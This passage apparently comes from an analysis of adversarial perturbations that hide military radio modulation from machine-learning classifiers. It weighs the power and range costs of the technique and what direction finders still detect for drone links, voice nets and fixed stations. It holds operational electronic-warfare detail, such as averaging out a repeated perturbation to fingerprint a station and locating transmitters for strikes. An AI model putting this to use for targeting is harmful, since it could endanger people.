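Watling and Sylvia describe a related deception, in which some communications systems imitate another system and drop the disguise when jamming makes the imitation unusable. An enemy can therefore jam a suspicious signal to see how it behaves. The same trick could work against a perturbed link if its operators switch off the perturbation to keep the message readable when reception gets worse.

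### What a perturbed signal still gives away

A direction finder works equally well on a perturbed signal. Suppose two antennas are half a metre apart and receive a signal at 300 MHz, where the wavelength is one metre. A wave arriving 30° off the line perpendicular to the pair travels a quarter of a metre farther to one antenna, which delays its phase there by 90°. The receiver finds that angle by multiplying the samples from one antenna by the complex conjugates of those from the other:

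(x + δ) · (x + δ)* · e^(jφ) = |x + δ|² · e^(jφ)

Here x is the signal, δ is the perturbation and φ is the phase difference between the antennas. The first factor on the right is a positive number, so neither the message nor the perturbation affects the angle. Savage's *Ukraine conflict* reports that the Ukrainian system Eter uses this general type of direction finding, called interferometry, and that its maker says it can also detect frequency-hopping radios.

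Bandwidth and timing remain visible too. BPSK, QPSK and 16-QAM signals with the same symbol rate and pulse shaping occupy the same bandwidth, and a perturbation that stays inside the signal's band does not change it. Armada International's *Speak Easy* says that Russia's P-187 radio is comparatively easy to identify because it always hops 50 times a second. A perturbation on each hop would not change that rate. The transmitter's hardware fingerprint also remains, unless the perturbation targets it.

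These traces can be enough for an attack. In a sector held by the enemy, almost any military transmission comes from a possible target, and a drone can check the location before striking. McGovern points out that cheap precision weapons have lowered the cost of attacking individual vehicles, so a vehicle is less protected by being too unimportant to shell. A false modulation label does not prevent direction finding in support of lethal strikes, which McGovern considers the most serious electronic threat to armoured battalions.

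The label matters even less when the traffic is encrypted. An eavesdropper without the key cannot read the message even with the right demodulator, so hiding the modulation does not make the message more secret. It may still protect the transmitter against a jammer that matches its waveform to the victim's, or against software that uses the modulation to guess what kind of unit is transmitting.

Even that protection shrinks if the eavesdropper recognises the radio. CRFS, which makes receivers, says in its *Hertz and Minds Report* that operators can program equipment to alert them when a signal matches the handheld radios of enemy squad commanders. Once the eavesdropper knows the radio's model, it can look up the few modulation schemes the radio supports and try them all. If the classifier's output were not on that list, the eavesdropper would simply know that the classifier was wrong.

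### The power penalty as distance

Hiding BPSK cost about 2 to 4 dB in Flowers and colleagues' simulations. A commander would want to know what that means on a map. If received power falls with the nth power of distance, a change of Δ decibels multiplies the range by

10^(Δ / 10n)

The path-loss exponent n is 2 in free space. When both antennas are close to flat ground, the wave reflected from the ground nearly cancels the direct wave at long distances, and n becomes 4.

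| Change | Free space | Near flat ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dB more power | Detectable 26% farther away | Detectable 12% farther away |
| 4 dB more power | Detectable 58% farther away | Detectable 26% farther away |
| 2 dB of margin lost at fixed power | Link range falls to 79% | Link range falls to 89% |
| 4 dB of margin lost at fixed power | Link range falls to 63% | Link range falls to 79% |

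The free-space column applies up to a distance of about 4πh₁h₂/λ, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights and λ is the wavelength, and the ground column applies beyond it. For two handheld radios 1.5 metres above the ground at 300 MHz, that distance is 28 metres, so the ground column applies to nearly all of their useful range. For a drone 100 metres up and a control antenna at 2 metres, at 900 MHz, it is about 7.5 km, so the free-space column applies to most flights. Hills, trees and buildings can make the losses much larger and less regular than those in either column.

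The squad's radios and the eavesdropper's receiver may face different propagation conditions. Watling and Sylvia expect receivers on drones to pick up weak transmissions from behind the front line, and an airborne receiver picks up signals from a ground radio under conditions closer to free space. A squad that raises its power by 2 dB to restore its range over the ground could become detectable from the air up to 26% farther away.

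A link with power to spare can absorb the penalty without losing range, but it could instead transmit with less power. McGovern advises units to use the lowest power that gets the message through. Cutting the power by 4 dB reduces the detection distance to 63% of its original value in free space and 79% near the ground. The area from which an enemy can detect the signal falls to 40% and 63%, respectively. Lower power protects the transmitter from direction finders as well as classifiers.

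### Three cases

The following estimates are inferred from the experiments and reports, and no field trial has tested them. They assume that the eavesdropper uses a learned classifier and that the transmitter has built a perturbation that works against it.

| | Drone link | Tactical voice net | Fixed station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter's gain | A drone detector may warn too late | Automatic sorting may overlook the net, or a jammer may choose a poor waveform | A short delay before analysts identify the modulation |
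| Transmitter's cost | Range, battery power and possibly video quality | A little range, plus new software or hardware in many radios | Continual changes to the perturbation |
| Eavesdropper's cost | Less warning, or a more complicated detector | More analyst time | Storage and computing |
| Eavesdropper's gain | A drone that cannot fly as far, or a stronger signal to locate | A stronger signal to locate | A distortion that may identify the station |

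#### A drone link

Much drone video is easy to intercept because it is analogue and unencrypted. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops D·Vision SDR RF Analyzer That Intercepts Drone Video* (2026) describes a pocket receiver that, according to its maker, displays such video from up to 10 km away. The receiver is built to look for two known analogue television standards, so a perturbation weak enough to leave the picture usable for the pilot would probably leave it usable for the eavesdropper too. The same device detects digital video from DJI Mavic drones at up to 2.5 km but cannot decode it. Changing to a digital link therefore protects the video better than perturbing an analogue one. In *Новий кишеньковий гаджет України спрямовує камери російських дронів проти них самих*, Сизов (2026) reports a Ukrainian presidential adviser's warning that such a change would blind this kind of receiver.

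Perturbation would seriously degrade a digital link. A loss of 2 dB cuts a range of 10 km to 7.9 km, and high-quality video needs a high data rate, which favours the dense constellations that tolerate perturbations worst. The enemy may also jam the whole band, which requires no knowledge of the drone's modulation. *Meatgrinder* describes Russian electronic warfare as aimed mainly at drones and rarely coordinated to spare other users. The remaining benefit is against detectors like DroneShield's, where a missed warning could deprive the defenders of seconds they need. But such a detector distinguishes drones from other signals, so a perturbation designed for a modulation classifier might not affect it. Сизов cites a newspaper report that some Russian drones steer themselves and emit no signal, so they would not need the technique.

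#### A tactical voice net

Encrypted digital voice is the most promising of the three cases. Speech needs few bits, so the radios can use a robust scheme, and a 2 dB penalty shortens their range near the ground by only 11%. Transmissions are short, and an eavesdropper with hundreds of signals to sort may never go back to one that its software has labelled uninteresting. The situation also changes quickly, so the information may lose its value after a delay of only a few minutes.

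The choice of modulation could undermine the technique. Radios often use constant-amplitude schemes, such as CPFSK, because their amplifiers can then run efficiently at full power. A perturbation makes the amplitude vary, but an amplifier at full power flattens those variations. This leaves only the changes in phase and removes about half the power of a small, evenly spread perturbation. CPFSK was also the scheme that Hameed and colleagues' perturbation failed to disguise, even in a simulation without such an amplifier. QPSK would be easier to disguise, but the amplifier would have to run below full power, which would reduce range further.

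For unencrypted analogue voice, the technique offers almost nothing against a listener with headphones. Encryption should come first.

#### A fixed station under long surveillance

A headquarters that transmits from one place for days gives the eavesdropper time to find its position, record its habits and analyse its signal offline. McGovern lists command posts, supply trains and maintenance points among the most exposed targets because they stay put and transmit steadily.

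Storing one universal perturbation and repeating it would be especially unwise on a battlefield, because the eavesdropper can recover the pattern by averaging. With a pattern of 128 samples at 800,000 samples a second, the eavesdropper can correct for frequency drift, then line up and average 1,000 successive slices from 0.16 seconds of signal. The message differs from slice to slice, so averaging reduces its power a thousandfold (30 dB), while the repeated pattern keeps its full strength. A perturbation that started 10 dB below the signal ends up 20 dB above what remains of it. The eavesdropper can then subtract the pattern from the recording and use it to recognise the station if it moves.

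A fixed station has more electricity and computing power than a handheld radio, so it can calculate a new perturbation for every slice. That prevents this averaging but leaves the constellation visible in a long recording. The station would gain more from McGovern's advice to place its antennas over a kilometre from the headquarters where possible, since an enemy that strikes the source of the signal would then miss the headquarters.
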